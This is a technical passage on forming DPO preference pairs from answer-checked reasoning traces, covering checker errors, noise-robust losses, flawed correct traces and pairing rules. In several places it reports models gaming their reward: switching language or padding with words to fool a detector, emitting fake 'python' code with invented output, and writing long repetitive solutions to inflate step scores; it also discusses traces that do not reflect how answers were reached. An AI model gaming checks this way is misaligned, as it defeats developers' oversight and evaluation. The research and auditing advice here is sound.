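False rejections therefore spoil pairs from easy problems, while false acceptances spoil pairs from hard ones. As the model improves, a larger share of the traces that the same checker rejects are also correct. When a problem's pass rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of its rejected traces that are actually wrong falls from 91% to 52%.

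Errors also create pairs that should not exist. If the model always solves a problem, that problem should never yield a pair, but with a 10% false rejection rate and eight traces it yields one 57% of the time, and both traces in the pair are right. A problem the model never solves yields a pair with a wrong chosen answer 8% of the time with eight traces and 47% of the time with 64.

For the 1,000 example problems in the previous section, this checker gives about 623 pairs at N = 8, while a perfect one gives 457. A developer who switches to a worse checker may therefore see the number of pairs rise. Of the 623 pairs, 389 contrast a right answer with a wrong one, 206 contrast two right answers and 27 contrast two wrong ones. On average, less than one pair has its labels reversed, because a reversal requires a false acceptance and a false rejection on the same problem.

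If the checker wrongly rejects a correct answer, both answers in a pair can be correct. DPO still lowers the probability of the rejected trace relative to the chosen one, and the most consistent difference between them is whatever caused the rejection. If that was a trailing full stop, the model learns to leave it out, which is harmless and reduces later false rejections. If it was a unit, the model may learn to omit units. A pair of two wrong answers is worse if the checker regularly accepts the same kind of mistake, because training then favours that mistake.

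The calculation treats errors as independent, but in practice they cluster. In his second study, Xin used 24,998 groups of eight traces to estimate a correlation of 0.53 between checker errors on traces for the same problem, although shared difficulty may account for part of it. Clustering was strong for fractions (0.47) and square roots (0.69), weak for trailing spaces (0.09) and absent for units. If every right trace ends in the same unrecognised fraction, the checker fails them all and the problem yields no pair. If only some right traces add a unit, the checker may pass some and fail others, so a pair can wrongly favour one right answer over another. Xu and colleagues observed the loss of whole problems early in GRPO training on 5,000 hard problems. The checker found no right trace for half of the problems in a batch, while the language models found none for only 35%.

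Wrong reference answers are the main source of fully reversed pairs, and better comparison code can't prevent these pairs. Mathematics collections contain some wrong answers, and other fields may have more. Gupta and Joshi cite one study that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query problems. A wrong reference answer does the most harm when it matches a mistake the model often makes, because the problem then yields a pair nearly every time. If it matches nothing the model writes, every trace is marked wrong and the problem yields no pairs.

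### Random and systematic errors in training

Most evidence on how checker errors affect the trained model comes from online reinforcement learning, where the model produces new traces for the checker at every update. Depending on the kind of error, the model can learn to cause false acceptances or avoid false rejections. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right, while a systematic error depends on something in the problem or the trace, such as its format, its language or a particular word.

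In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (May 2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared random and systematic errors in controlled experiments. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums of several decimal numbers, which can be checked perfectly, and added one type of checking error at a time. Moderate random errors slowed training but had little effect on final accuracy. Systematic false rejections had the same result, because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive words that misled the language detector.

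Systematic false acceptances did more lasting harm. One checker passed any answer within a set relative distance of the right one. By about step 50 it was passing almost every trace, so its labels no longer distinguished between them, and learning stopped at a mediocre level. In another experiment, the checker passed any trace that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The "Certainly" model put the word in front of mostly correct reasoning, while the "python" model learned to replace the arithmetic with imitation code and an invented output.

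The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker passed, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. The checker then falsely accepted fewer answers at the start, but training ended worse, probably because the model learned to overshoot or undershoot. Switching to the perfect checker every tenth step largely rescued the stalled runs, but the collapsing run needed it every second step.

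These results all come from one simple task with artificial errors. In studies of mathematics word problems, random errors also did limited harm, though not for every model. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with GRPO. With 10% of verdicts flipped at random, two runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from a correct checker. With a checker that looked only at the answer's format, they kept 30% and 16%. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, against 75.9% without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. They also report that wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes did steadily more harm as their share grew, from a loss of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points when every reference answer was wrong.

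Preference pairs may tolerate random errors less well than these results suggest. In the simplest form of GRPO, which subtracts the group average and does not rescale, the errors multiply the average useful part of the update by 1 − a − b, whatever the difficulty. With a = 1% and b = 10%, 89% of it remains. A preference pair gives the failed trace as much weight as the passed one, even when failures are rare and many of them are mislabelled. At a pass rate of 0.9, the chosen trace is right over 99% of the time, but the rejected trace is also right 48% of the time, so the average contrast is about 52% of what a perfect checker would provide.

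### DPO with wrong labels

Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, points out that, at the start of DPO training, a reversed pair produces exactly the opposite update to the correct one. Later it has more influence than the correct pair would, by a factor of e raised to the power of the margin the model has built up for the true order. In the worked example in the first section, the margin was 0.5 and the correct pair had a weight of 0.38. The same pair reversed would have a weight of 0.62, or 1.65 times as much. DPO gives more weight to pairs the model ranks contrary to their labels, so as the model learns to prefer right answers, mislabelled pairs make up a growing part of its training.

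Researchers have proposed several losses that allow for this. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyse two of them. Both assume that someone has swapped the labels of each pair with the same probability ε. If L is the ordinary DPO loss for the pair as labelled and L′ is the loss with the labels swapped, they are

$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)L + \varepsilon L'$$

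$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Conservative DPO (cDPO) treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε. Its loss is lowest at a finite margin, log((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 2.2 for ε = 0.1, so a single mislabelled pair can't pull the model indefinitely. Robust DPO (rDPO) adjusts the loss so that, if labels are swapped with probability ε, the effects of the swaps cancel on average and the expected loss equals the loss on the true labels. Unlike cDPO, it keeps pushing the margin up however large the margin gets. The correction also raises the bound on the trained model's error by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 at ε = 0.1 and 2.5 at ε = 0.3. Chowdhury and colleagues found rDPO more robust than cDPO on film-review sentiment and on conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness.

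Most other tests also swap labels at random in general preference data. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), each additional 10 points of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points while the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points once it passed 40%. Losses designed for noisy labels reduce the damage but don't remove it. With up to 30% of labels swapped in a safety dataset, *CompassDPO* (2026) found that cDPO and rDPO degraded more slowly than plain DPO, but still noticeably. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) proposed a loss called Dr. DPO, whose accuracy at ranking test pairs fell from 66.2% on clean data to 58.8% with 40% of pairs swapped. cDPO's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 55.3%, so Dr. DPO already had most of its advantage on clean data.

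These robust losses can do worse than plain DPO when the labels are good. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which trained models to turn health workers' priorities into reward functions, plain DPO scored 55.0 on clean data, while two robust losses scored 40.0 and 35.3. With moderate noise, plain DPO scored 45.0 and the robust losses scored 54.8 and 63.9.

Swapped labels also poorly describe an answer checker's errors. In the example with 623 pairs, more than a third were faulty but almost none were reversed. The right target for a pair of two right answers is no preference, which neither cDPO nor rDPO offers. *PLC-DPO* (2026) comes closer by estimating whether each pair's label is correct, swapped or a tie. It did better than the other losses on a chat test at swap rates from 5% to 30%, but that test contained no ties made by an answer checker. A single ε for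 all pairs also fits poorly, because the share of faulty pairs depends strongly on the pass rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the swap probability vary from pair to pair, and for checked answers a developer could at least base it on the pass rate.

Leaving out doubtful pairs may work better than changing the loss. Lin trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on pairs labelled by a judge model. The chosen response was right in only 41% of the pairs, but the labels were reversed in just 12%. Accuracy on held-out questions was 51.4% before training, 50.5% after plain DPO and 52.0% after rDPO. Keeping only the pairs whose chosen response the judge rated with high confidence gave 54.0%. The held-out set had only 200 questions, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Lin's experiments also show that accuracy on the training questions can hide a decline on held-out ones.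 Across six combinations of model and judge, plain DPO raised accuracy on the training questions by 3.5 points on average and lowered it on held-out ones by 1.4.

Rao and colleagues ran the closest test with checked mathematics answers. They used false reference answers, and accuracy was 12.7% after four rounds of DPO at N = 2.

### From one round to the next

Offline training rules out the fastest route to exploitation. The developer samples and labels all the traces before the first update, so if the model drifts towards "python", training can't reinforce its new outputs until the next round. Within a round, the checker's errors are a fixed set of wrong labels, but the model can still learn from any pattern in them. If traces with a certain habit pass more often than they should, they are overrepresented among the chosen traces, and DPO makes the habit more common.

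In the next round, the developer samples from this changed model. More traces now have the habit, so more of them pass by mistake, and the new pairs can strengthen the habit again. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested whether repeated training on a model's own outputs amplifies a trait, and found that it usually did not. The main exception was DPO with each round continuing from the previous round's model. This could amplify the trait while the text still looked coherent, but the amplification disappeared when every round restarted from the initial model. The experiment did not involve an answer checker, but restarting is a simple precaution for a developer who suspects a systematic error.

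Even if an error the checker misses doesn't become more common, it makes up a growing share of all errors as training removes the others. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes self-training as a selection process that removes the errors a checker can detect and keeps the rest. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are wrong in ways the checker detects and 1% are wrong in ways it misses. If training cuts the first group to 5% and leaves the second unchanged, the undetected errors rise from about 5% of all errors to about 17%. Accuracy measured by the same checker will rise throughout, so a developer needs a different checker, or a person, to see the change.

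### How to audit a checker

The easiest way to test the checker requires no model. The developer uses it to compare every reference answer with itself, then with copies that have a full stop added, a line break added, a fraction written as a decimal or, for whole numbers, the value increased by one. The checker should accept all of these except the increased value. This test takes minutes and would have exposed most of the faults that Xin found. The checker should also report crashes separately from correct and incorrect answers. Online training requires a reward for every trace, but a developer forming pairs can leave out any trace the checker could not parse.

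Manual checking should start where the calculation predicts errors. To find false rejections, the developer samples about 100 rejected traces from problems with a measured pass rate above 0.8 and compares only their final answers with the reference answers. The true pass rate on these problems can be even higher. With the error rates used above, a problem with a true pass rate of 1 would have a measured pass rate of 0.9, and all of its rejected traces would be right. If the sample contains no right answers, the share of right answers among all rejected traces from these problems is probably below 3%.

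To find false acceptances, the developer checks a similar number of chosen traces from problems on which only one or two traces passed. This takes longer, because the stored answer may be wrong, so the reader has to solve the problem or find an independent solution. The reader also finds flawed correct traces, which reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A random sample of all pairs would be a poor substitute for either group, because it would come mostly from problems of middling difficulty, where the labels are most reliable.

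Errors with a common cause usually have a simple fix, such as removing a full stop or requiring exact equality for whole numbers. Because the traces are already stored, the developer can rerun the corrected checker and rebuild the pairs without sampling again. For false rejections that no simple rule would catch, a small language model can recheck only the failed answers. In GRPO training, Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points on average from adding such a model, but one that they had fine-tuned for the task could be exploited. The developer therefore needs to look for the model's false acceptances in the same way, by reading chosen traces from hard problems. It is worth repeating the audit in every round, since more problems are easy for a stronger model and it may write its answers in new ways.

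## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Even an answer checker that never makes a mistake puts some bad reasoning among the chosen traces, because it compares only final answers. Here is another solution to the clips problem:

> Natalia sold twice as many clips in May, which makes 96. The average of 48 and 96 is 72. The answer is 72.

This trace changes "half as many" to "twice as many" and then averages the two months instead of adding them. The two mistakes cancel for any number of clips in April, and the checker correctly passes 72. If this trace is paired with the earlier one that stopped at 24, it becomes the chosen trace. DPO then raises the probability of its two wrong steps relative to the correct division in the other trace.

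A flawed correct trace reaches the right final answer through invalid reasoning. Many papers call it a false positive, a term that also covers false acceptances, where the checker passes a wrong answer. Better comparison code can prevent false acceptances, but it can't detect flawed correct traces.

### Guessing

Models are most likely to reach the right answer by luck on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question with four options, writes a few plausible sentences and picks an option at random. Its pass rate is 0.25, so with N = 30 traces, seven or eight pass on average, all by luck. The question then yields a pair with probability 1 − 0.25³⁰ − 0.75³⁰, or 99.98%. With N = 8, the probability is still 90%. Training on such a pair can teach the model which option is right for this one question, but the reasoning in the chosen trace is no better than in the rejected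 one.

If a model guesses at random on a four-option multiple-choice question, its expected pass rate is 0.25. That rate is also typical of a hard problem that the model sometimes solves, so a histogram of pass rates would not distinguish the two. If the answer were instead a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing would yield a pair from 30 traces only 3% of the time.

Most real cases lie between knowing and guessing. Let v be the probability that a trace reasons validly, and assume that valid reasoning always ends in the right answer. Let g be the probability that a flawed trace ends in the right answer anyway. The flawed share of the correct traces is then

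$$\frac{(1-v)\,g}{v+(1-v)\,g}$$

| Probability of valid reasoning (v) | g = 0.25 | g = 0.05 | g = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 31% | 8% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 83% | 50% |

The share of correct traces that are flawed rises steeply as valid reasoning becomes rarer, even when flawed reasoning is no more likely to reach the right answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the expected reward in online training in the same way. Checking the final answer measures only the pass rate, which is the denominator of this share. A pass rate of about 0.33 could come from v = 0.1 and g = 0.25, with 69% of the correct traces flawed, or from v = 0.29 and g = 0.05, with 11% flawed.

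### Six kinds of flawed correct trace

Models can reach right answers by wrong reasoning in ways other than random guessing. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Four annotators then examined its solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks and sorted the flaws in those with correct final answers into six types.

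| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0, when the solution happens to be x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Checking that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concluding that it always is | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct x = 1003 after several confused steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
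| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest area does belong to the equilateral one | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

Some of these errors do more damage as training data than others. A model that forgets to check for division by zero still has a method that works on most similar problems, but a model that cancels digits will get almost all other fractions wrong. A miracle step gives the model no method to learn.

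One trace can contain several types of error. Asked to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation, the model tried two wrong pairs and then wrote down the right one without deriving it. It checked this pair only for n = 1 and declared it the only solution. It also treated applying a function twice as squaring the function, which happened not to affect the answer.

Mang and colleagues also looked for the source of the miracle steps. They had the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. One benchmark was the AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared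 with 63% of problems whose solutions had other flaws.

Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised some of the answers during its original training. When a derivation fails, the model can jump to the remembered result, and the trace is still labelled correct because the label is based on the answer. They call the link a correlation because the model may also have narrowed down the answers by rules of thumb. Either way, flawed reasoning can still reach the correct answer when the range of possible answers is large.

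### How common they are

Researchers were comparing supervision of answers with supervision of steps before anyone trained generators on answer-checked pairs. According to Ye and colleagues, Lightman and colleagues showed in 2023 that a reward model trained on a label for every step was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers, but people had to label each step. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 later did so well with rewards for answers alone that some researchers considered the question settled. Studies from 2025 and 2026 reopened the question by checking the reasoning behind right answers.

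Estimates of how many correct answers come from flawed reasoning vary. Ye and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to audit 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flawed reasoning in 26% of those with correct answers. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen3-32B as the judge and found flaws in 20% to 40% of traces with correct answers from three models.

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 competition problems with a definite answer. The models answered 117 correctly, but mathematics graduate students judged the reasoning sound in only 49.6% of those. They judged it sound in none of the 13 correct answers to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The students applied a standard close to that of a written proof. Every step had to follow from the ones before, and generalising from a few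 examples counted as an error. The gap between correct answers and sound reasoning is widest on olympiad problems because their answers are often much easier to guess from small cases than to prove.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, applied a milder standard that let annotators ignore slips that did not affect the answer. They still found that the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning grew with the difficulty of the benchmark and depended on the kind of model. On AIME problems, this share was lower for a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics than for a general 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors. Generating more solutions and letting a reward model choose among them did not eliminate correct answers with flawed reasoning.

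Part of the spread comes from the judges. Wang and colleagues found that even GPT-4o was poor at spotting flawed reasoning in traces that reached the correct answer. Ding and colleagues found that many smaller models had the opposite fault and flagged harmless details, such as an unsimplified fraction. A graded scale can help. In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026), two judge models sorted 239 AIME traces with correct answers by whether the answer depended on the flaw, and they agreed on 228. But two models can agree and both be wrong, so a developer who wants a trustworthy rate needs to have people read at least a sample.

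### Successes that take many attempts

Flawed correct traces are more common on hard problems, and sampling more traces brings more hard problems into the training set. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao and colleagues use these two facts to argue against large N. If a problem produces its only passing trace on attempt N, its observed pass rate is 1/N, and luck could account for a larger share of that rate as N grows. If flawed traces pass 5% of the time on every problem, the formula above gives a flawed share of passing traces of 5% at an observed pass rate of 1/2, 37% at 1/8, 79% at 1/16 and 100% at 1/20.

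This calculation assumes that a lucky correct answer is equally likely on every problem, which Rao and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. A larger N only adds problems whose passing traces were already less reliable, without making any individual trace worse.

The test of the prediction used eight traces per problem from Qwen3-8B, with the problems grouped by how many attempts it took to get a pair. Three mathematics PhDs rated 100 passing traces from each group without knowing which group a trace came from.

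| Attempts needed for a pair | Judged faulty by people | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 traces per group, the rise from 28% to 49% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the step from 28% to 35% could be. The two judge models rated 1,000 traces per group and found the same trend at much lower rates, so a developer relying on them would miss most of the faults. Only one person rated each trace, so the consistency of the human ratings is unknown. The percentages also include wrong answers that the checker had accepted, so the share of traces with correct answers but flawed reasoning may be somewhat lower.

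The ratings are good evidence that late successes are less trustworthy. Rao and colleagues also claim that these traces make the trained model worse, but their evidence for this is weaker. With N = 16, a Llama-3.1-8B model averaged 21.5% on five mathematics tests after one round of DPO and 20.7% after four. They attribute the decline to lucky traces, but had no one rate the traces from the later rounds.

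The model's drift from its starting point could also explain the decline. The earlier KL divergence bound implies that the problems that enter only at a larger N require a larger shift, even if every chosen trace is sound. And when Rao and colleagues fixed the number of pairs at 5,000, accuracy was practically the same for every N, although their text describes a fall at N = 16.

The test with 20% false reference answers, described earlier, is also unclear. The model matched a false answer far more often at N = 16 than at N = 2, but this did not lead to lower accuracy here. After four rounds the N = 16 run scored 19.1%, while the N = 2 run had fallen to 12.7%, below the untrained model's 17.9%. Rao and colleagues attribute the fall to a shortage of pairs at N = 2, but the false answers had reduced the number of pairs by only 12%. The test is also indirect, because traces that match a false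 reference answer have wrong final answers, unlike lucky traces.

### Correcting failed traces instead of searching for lucky ones

Rao and colleagues propose PACE (Proximal Alignment via Corrective Exploration), which samples only two traces per problem instead of a large number N. If one is right and the other wrong, they form an ordinary pair. If both are right, the method drops the problem. If both are wrong, the model receives the problem, one of its failed attempts and the reference answer, and writes a corrected solution. This solution becomes the chosen trace, and a failed attempt becomes the rejected one.

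Giving the model the answer is similar to using hints in STaR. ReST-EM dropped those hints because they led to more right answers with wrong reasoning. To filter out such solutions, PACE removes the final answer from the corrected solution and has the model finish from the remaining steps by greedy decoding. It keeps the pair only if the model reaches the reference answer again.

The filter tests whether the steps lead this model to the answer, which is a weaker test than checking whether the steps are valid. In one corrected solution printed by Rao and colleagues, the model must find |a + z| for an imaginary number z. It derives 2b = a where the correct relation is 2b = −a, then sets b = −1 and a = 2, which contradicts its own equation. Later it writes |−1 + 2i| instead of |2 − i|. Both equal √5, so the final answer is right. The solution contains the kind of flaw the method is meant to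 avoid, and Rao and colleagues concede that some minor logical errors remain.

In comparison runs with the Llama model, the full method reached 22.2% accuracy, and 21.0% without the filter. When the model was given only the answer, without its failed attempt, accuracy was 18.0%, about the same as before training. Fine-tuning on the corrected solutions alone gave 11.0%, so the method depended on the contrast with the failed attempts.

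Against ordinary sampling, the results vary by model.

| Model | PACE | N = 2 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.2% | 21.7% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.6% | 56.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with extended reasoning | 40.6% | 37.6% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, without extended reasoning | 34.1% | 33.7% | 36.3% |

On Qwen3-4B, PACE scored 57.5%, just below the 57.8% for N = 16. Many of the differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. In the last row of the table, accuracy rose with every increase in N, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that large N degrades the training data. The gain in speed is better established, since N = 16 took 5.2 times as long per problem as PACE on Qwen3-4B for about the same accuracy.

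### Why training on answers still improves reasoning

This kind of training can improve a model even when the right answer is easy to guess. Pang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on pairs from ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, so a random guess is right about a quarter of the time. The model's accuracy on the ARC-Challenge test rose from 77.8% to 86.7%.

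This gain probably arose because the model could often do better than guess, for example by ruling out two of the options, and its better reasoning passed the answer check more often. If it had either always answered a question correctly or guessed blindly, the gain would be hard to explain, because the questions it always got right would have produced no pairs and every pair would have come from guesses. Some of the gain may have come from learning simpler things, such as finishing with an answer in the required format.

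The formula for the flawed share leads to the same conclusion. With v = 0.1 and g = 0.25, only 31% of the chosen traces reason validly, but none of the rejected ones do, because valid reasoning always passes under the formula's assumptions. About a third of the pairs therefore favour valid reasoning over flawed, and the rest compare two flawed traces. Lucky passes weaken the preference for valid reasoning but don't reverse it, and they remove it only when the model never reasons validly. However, this argument doesn't account for training also raising g, which it can do. If guessing early or recalling answers makes flawed traces pass more often, the pairs favour those habits too.

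*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that rewarding answers alone encourages correct reasoning in online training. It measures this with CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K traces has both a right answer and correct reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each trace several times. Because judge models can be unreliable, the paper compares three rules for combining the verdicts, ranging from requiring one favourable verdict to requiring that all be favourable. Its theoretical result covers only the training problems and does not guarantee that the better reasoning will extend to new ones.

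Ding and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily during reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the share of correct-answer traces with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. If accuracy climbs from 40% to 60% and that share stays at 30%, the proportion of all traces with both a correct answer and sound reasoning rises from 28% to 42%. The model reasons soundly more often, but its correct answers are no more likely than before to come from sound reasoning.

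In another run, Ding and colleagues treated traces that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning as failures from the start. Accuracy rose more slowly at first but ended higher. They conclude that such traces help while a model can seldom produce sound ones, but hinder it later.

### Filters that score the reasoning

A developer can try to remove flawed traces before forming pairs. PROF, a filter by Ye and colleagues, uses a process reward model to score every step, then averages the scores over each trace. For each problem, it ranks traces with right answers separately from those with wrong answers. It keeps the right-answer traces with the highest averages, along with either a random selection of the wrong-answer traces or those with the lowest averages.

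Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct traces removed 66% of the flawed ones. Discarding a random half would have removed 50%, so the scores are informative but far from precise. If 26% of 1,000 correct traces were flawed, this filter would discard about 173 flawed traces and 327 sound ones. About 18% of the remaining 500 would be flawed.

The filter nonetheless improved accuracy in GRPO training. The average over five mathematics tests rose from 49.9% to 51.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 37.2% to 40.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. These results use whichever way of selecting wrong traces worked better for each model. When Ye and colleagues added the step scores directly to the reward, the averages fell to 47.3% and 35.3% because the models learned to write long, repetitive solutions that earned high scores. Using such scores to select offline pairs should be safer, since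 the model cannot adapt to the scorer until the next round.

Claude found flaws in 8% of correct test responses from the trained GRPO model and 6% from the trained PROF model. The rate before training was 26%, though that audit covered different problems. Most of the improvement came with training on answers alone, since the GRPO model did almost as well as the PROF model. Ding and colleagues instead observed a steady 30% during training, which may be because the problems and judges were different.

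PROF may not filter out any lucky right answers on hard problems, where they are most common, and this limits its use for preference pairs. It tries to keep equal numbers of right and wrong traces, so if it keeps 8 of 16 traces and four or fewer are right, it keeps all the right ones. A method that ranks traces against each other can't help when a problem has only one correct trace. Such problems need an absolute standard, and the developer must be willing to drop them.

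Mang and colleagues provide such a standard by having Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking guide, or rubric, for each problem. A 4-billion-parameter model then scores each trace from 0 to 10 against the rubric. This method detected traces that reached the right answer by flawed reasoning with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.69, compared with 0.38 for a process reward model and 0.55 for a general instruction to look for flaws. Even so, 17.6% of the traces it scored 10 were flawed.

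In online training, replacing the answer check with rubric scores cut miracle steps from 175 to 50. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the model wrote out more of its working. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a correct answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores used to train the scoring model, and judged these solutions. A comparison with human ratings showed no sign that Gemini favoured the rubric-trained model, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of rubrics from that of learning from a stronger model.

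Ding and colleagues use a penalty that adjusts to the model's progress. A trace with a correct answer earns 1 if its reasoning is sound and 0 if it is flawed, and a trace with a wrong answer earns −1. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so training reinforces flawed correct traces when most traces are wrong and the average is below 0, and discourages them when most are right and the average is above 0. A developer could imitate this in preference pairs by preferring sound correct traces to flawed ones, and flawed correct traces to wrong ones only on the hardest problems. None of these studies tested that with DPO.

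All these filters rely on a model to judge the reasoning, which the answer check was supposed to make unnecessary. A poor judge can lead to worse results than the answer check alone. *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (Amjith, Dusad and colleagues, 2025) reports a small trial with Qwen3-4B in which accuracy was 31% with a judge model that gave partial credit for steps, and 34% with only the answer check.

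Removing multiple-choice questions takes fewer resources and needs no judge. It eliminates cases where g is 0.25 or more, but it also removes much of the available material outside mathematics. A developer can sometimes keep the question and lower g by deleting the options. This doesn't work for questions such as "Which of the following is a mammal?", which make no sense without their options.

One could also keep multiple-choice questions only when the model does clearly better than chance. A model that guesses among four options gets 13 or more of 30 traces right only about 2% of the time, so requiring at least 13 would exclude nearly all questions on which the model is purely guessing. It would also exclude some questions on which the model reasons well in only a few traces. Neither measure prevents miracle steps, since a model that has memorised an answer can recall it without seeing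 the options and can have a high pass rate.

### Whether a trace shows how the model reached its answer

Even a valid trace may not be a true account of how the model reached its answer. A model can settle on an answer first and then write a sound derivation of it. Such a trace would pass both a filter that scores reasoning and a check by a human reader. Ye and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which reasoning models often failed to mention in their traces the cues that had influenced them. Mang and colleagues suspect that some answers were memorised. If so, the written steps would not be the source of those answers either.

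Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much the answer depends on the trace. They cut the reasoning off after each token and made the model answer at once. If p_k is the probability of its eventual answer after the first k of T tokens, their measure of causal importance is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

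where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, here between giving and not giving that answer. If the model is already 95% sure of its answer before it writes anything, and 97% sure at the end, the score is close to zero. A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the trace contains enough information for an outsider. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the trace and check whether another model reaches the same answer with and without seeing the question.

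Training Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks with rewards for right answers alone improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. By the end, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means the model's answer was largely determined before it wrote the reasoning. On tasks where both measures were low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

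Many of these were puzzles that a small model can learn to solve without written steps. The answer to a long calculation probably depends more on the trace, and on a geometry task both measures went up. The study used online training, but DPO on answer-checked pairs relies on the same information, so a trace that had no influence on the answer gets the same label as one whose every step mattered. A developer who wants to monitor a model by reading its traces therefore can't treat rising accuracy as evidence that the traces are faithful, and should run the truncation test before and after training.

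Yu and colleagues also found two remedies. Fine-tuning on a small set of high-quality traces before reinforcement learning raised both causal importance and sufficiency, and both kept improving during the training that followed. Adding rewards for these two measures also raised them, without any expert traces, and accuracy matched that of training on answers alone.

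## Matching correct with incorrect solutions, and what the pair teaches besides correctness

After the answer check and any filter on the reasoning, each usable problem has a set of correct traces and a set of incorrect ones. The developer must then choose which correct trace to pair with which incorrect one. The choice matters because DPO acts on whole traces, so the model can learn any consistent difference between the two sides, including length and layout.

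### Pairing rules

Suppose again that 12 of 30 traces for the clips problem are correct. Random matching draws one trace from those 12 and one from the other 18. Using all 216 possible pairs puts each correct trace in 18 of them, so training repeats the same text many times.

Pang and colleagues pair the first correct trace with the first incorrect one, the second with the second, and so on, returning to the top of whichever list runs out. Ten pairs for the clips problem would contain ten different correct traces and ten different incorrect ones.

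None of these rules depends on what the traces contain. A developer can instead pair each incorrect trace with the most similar correct one. The two then probably share a method and differ mainly where the incorrect trace goes wrong. A common measure of similarity is edit distance, the minimum number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.

Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Probability-Consistent Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, also use the model's own probabilities. Their method, PCPO, starts from all combinations and keeps, for each wrong trace, the 8 right traces at the smallest edit distance. It then lines up the tokens that the two traces have in common and gives each shared token t the score

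$$c_t = \exp\bigl(-\left|\log P_w(t) - \log P_l(t)\right|\bigr)$$

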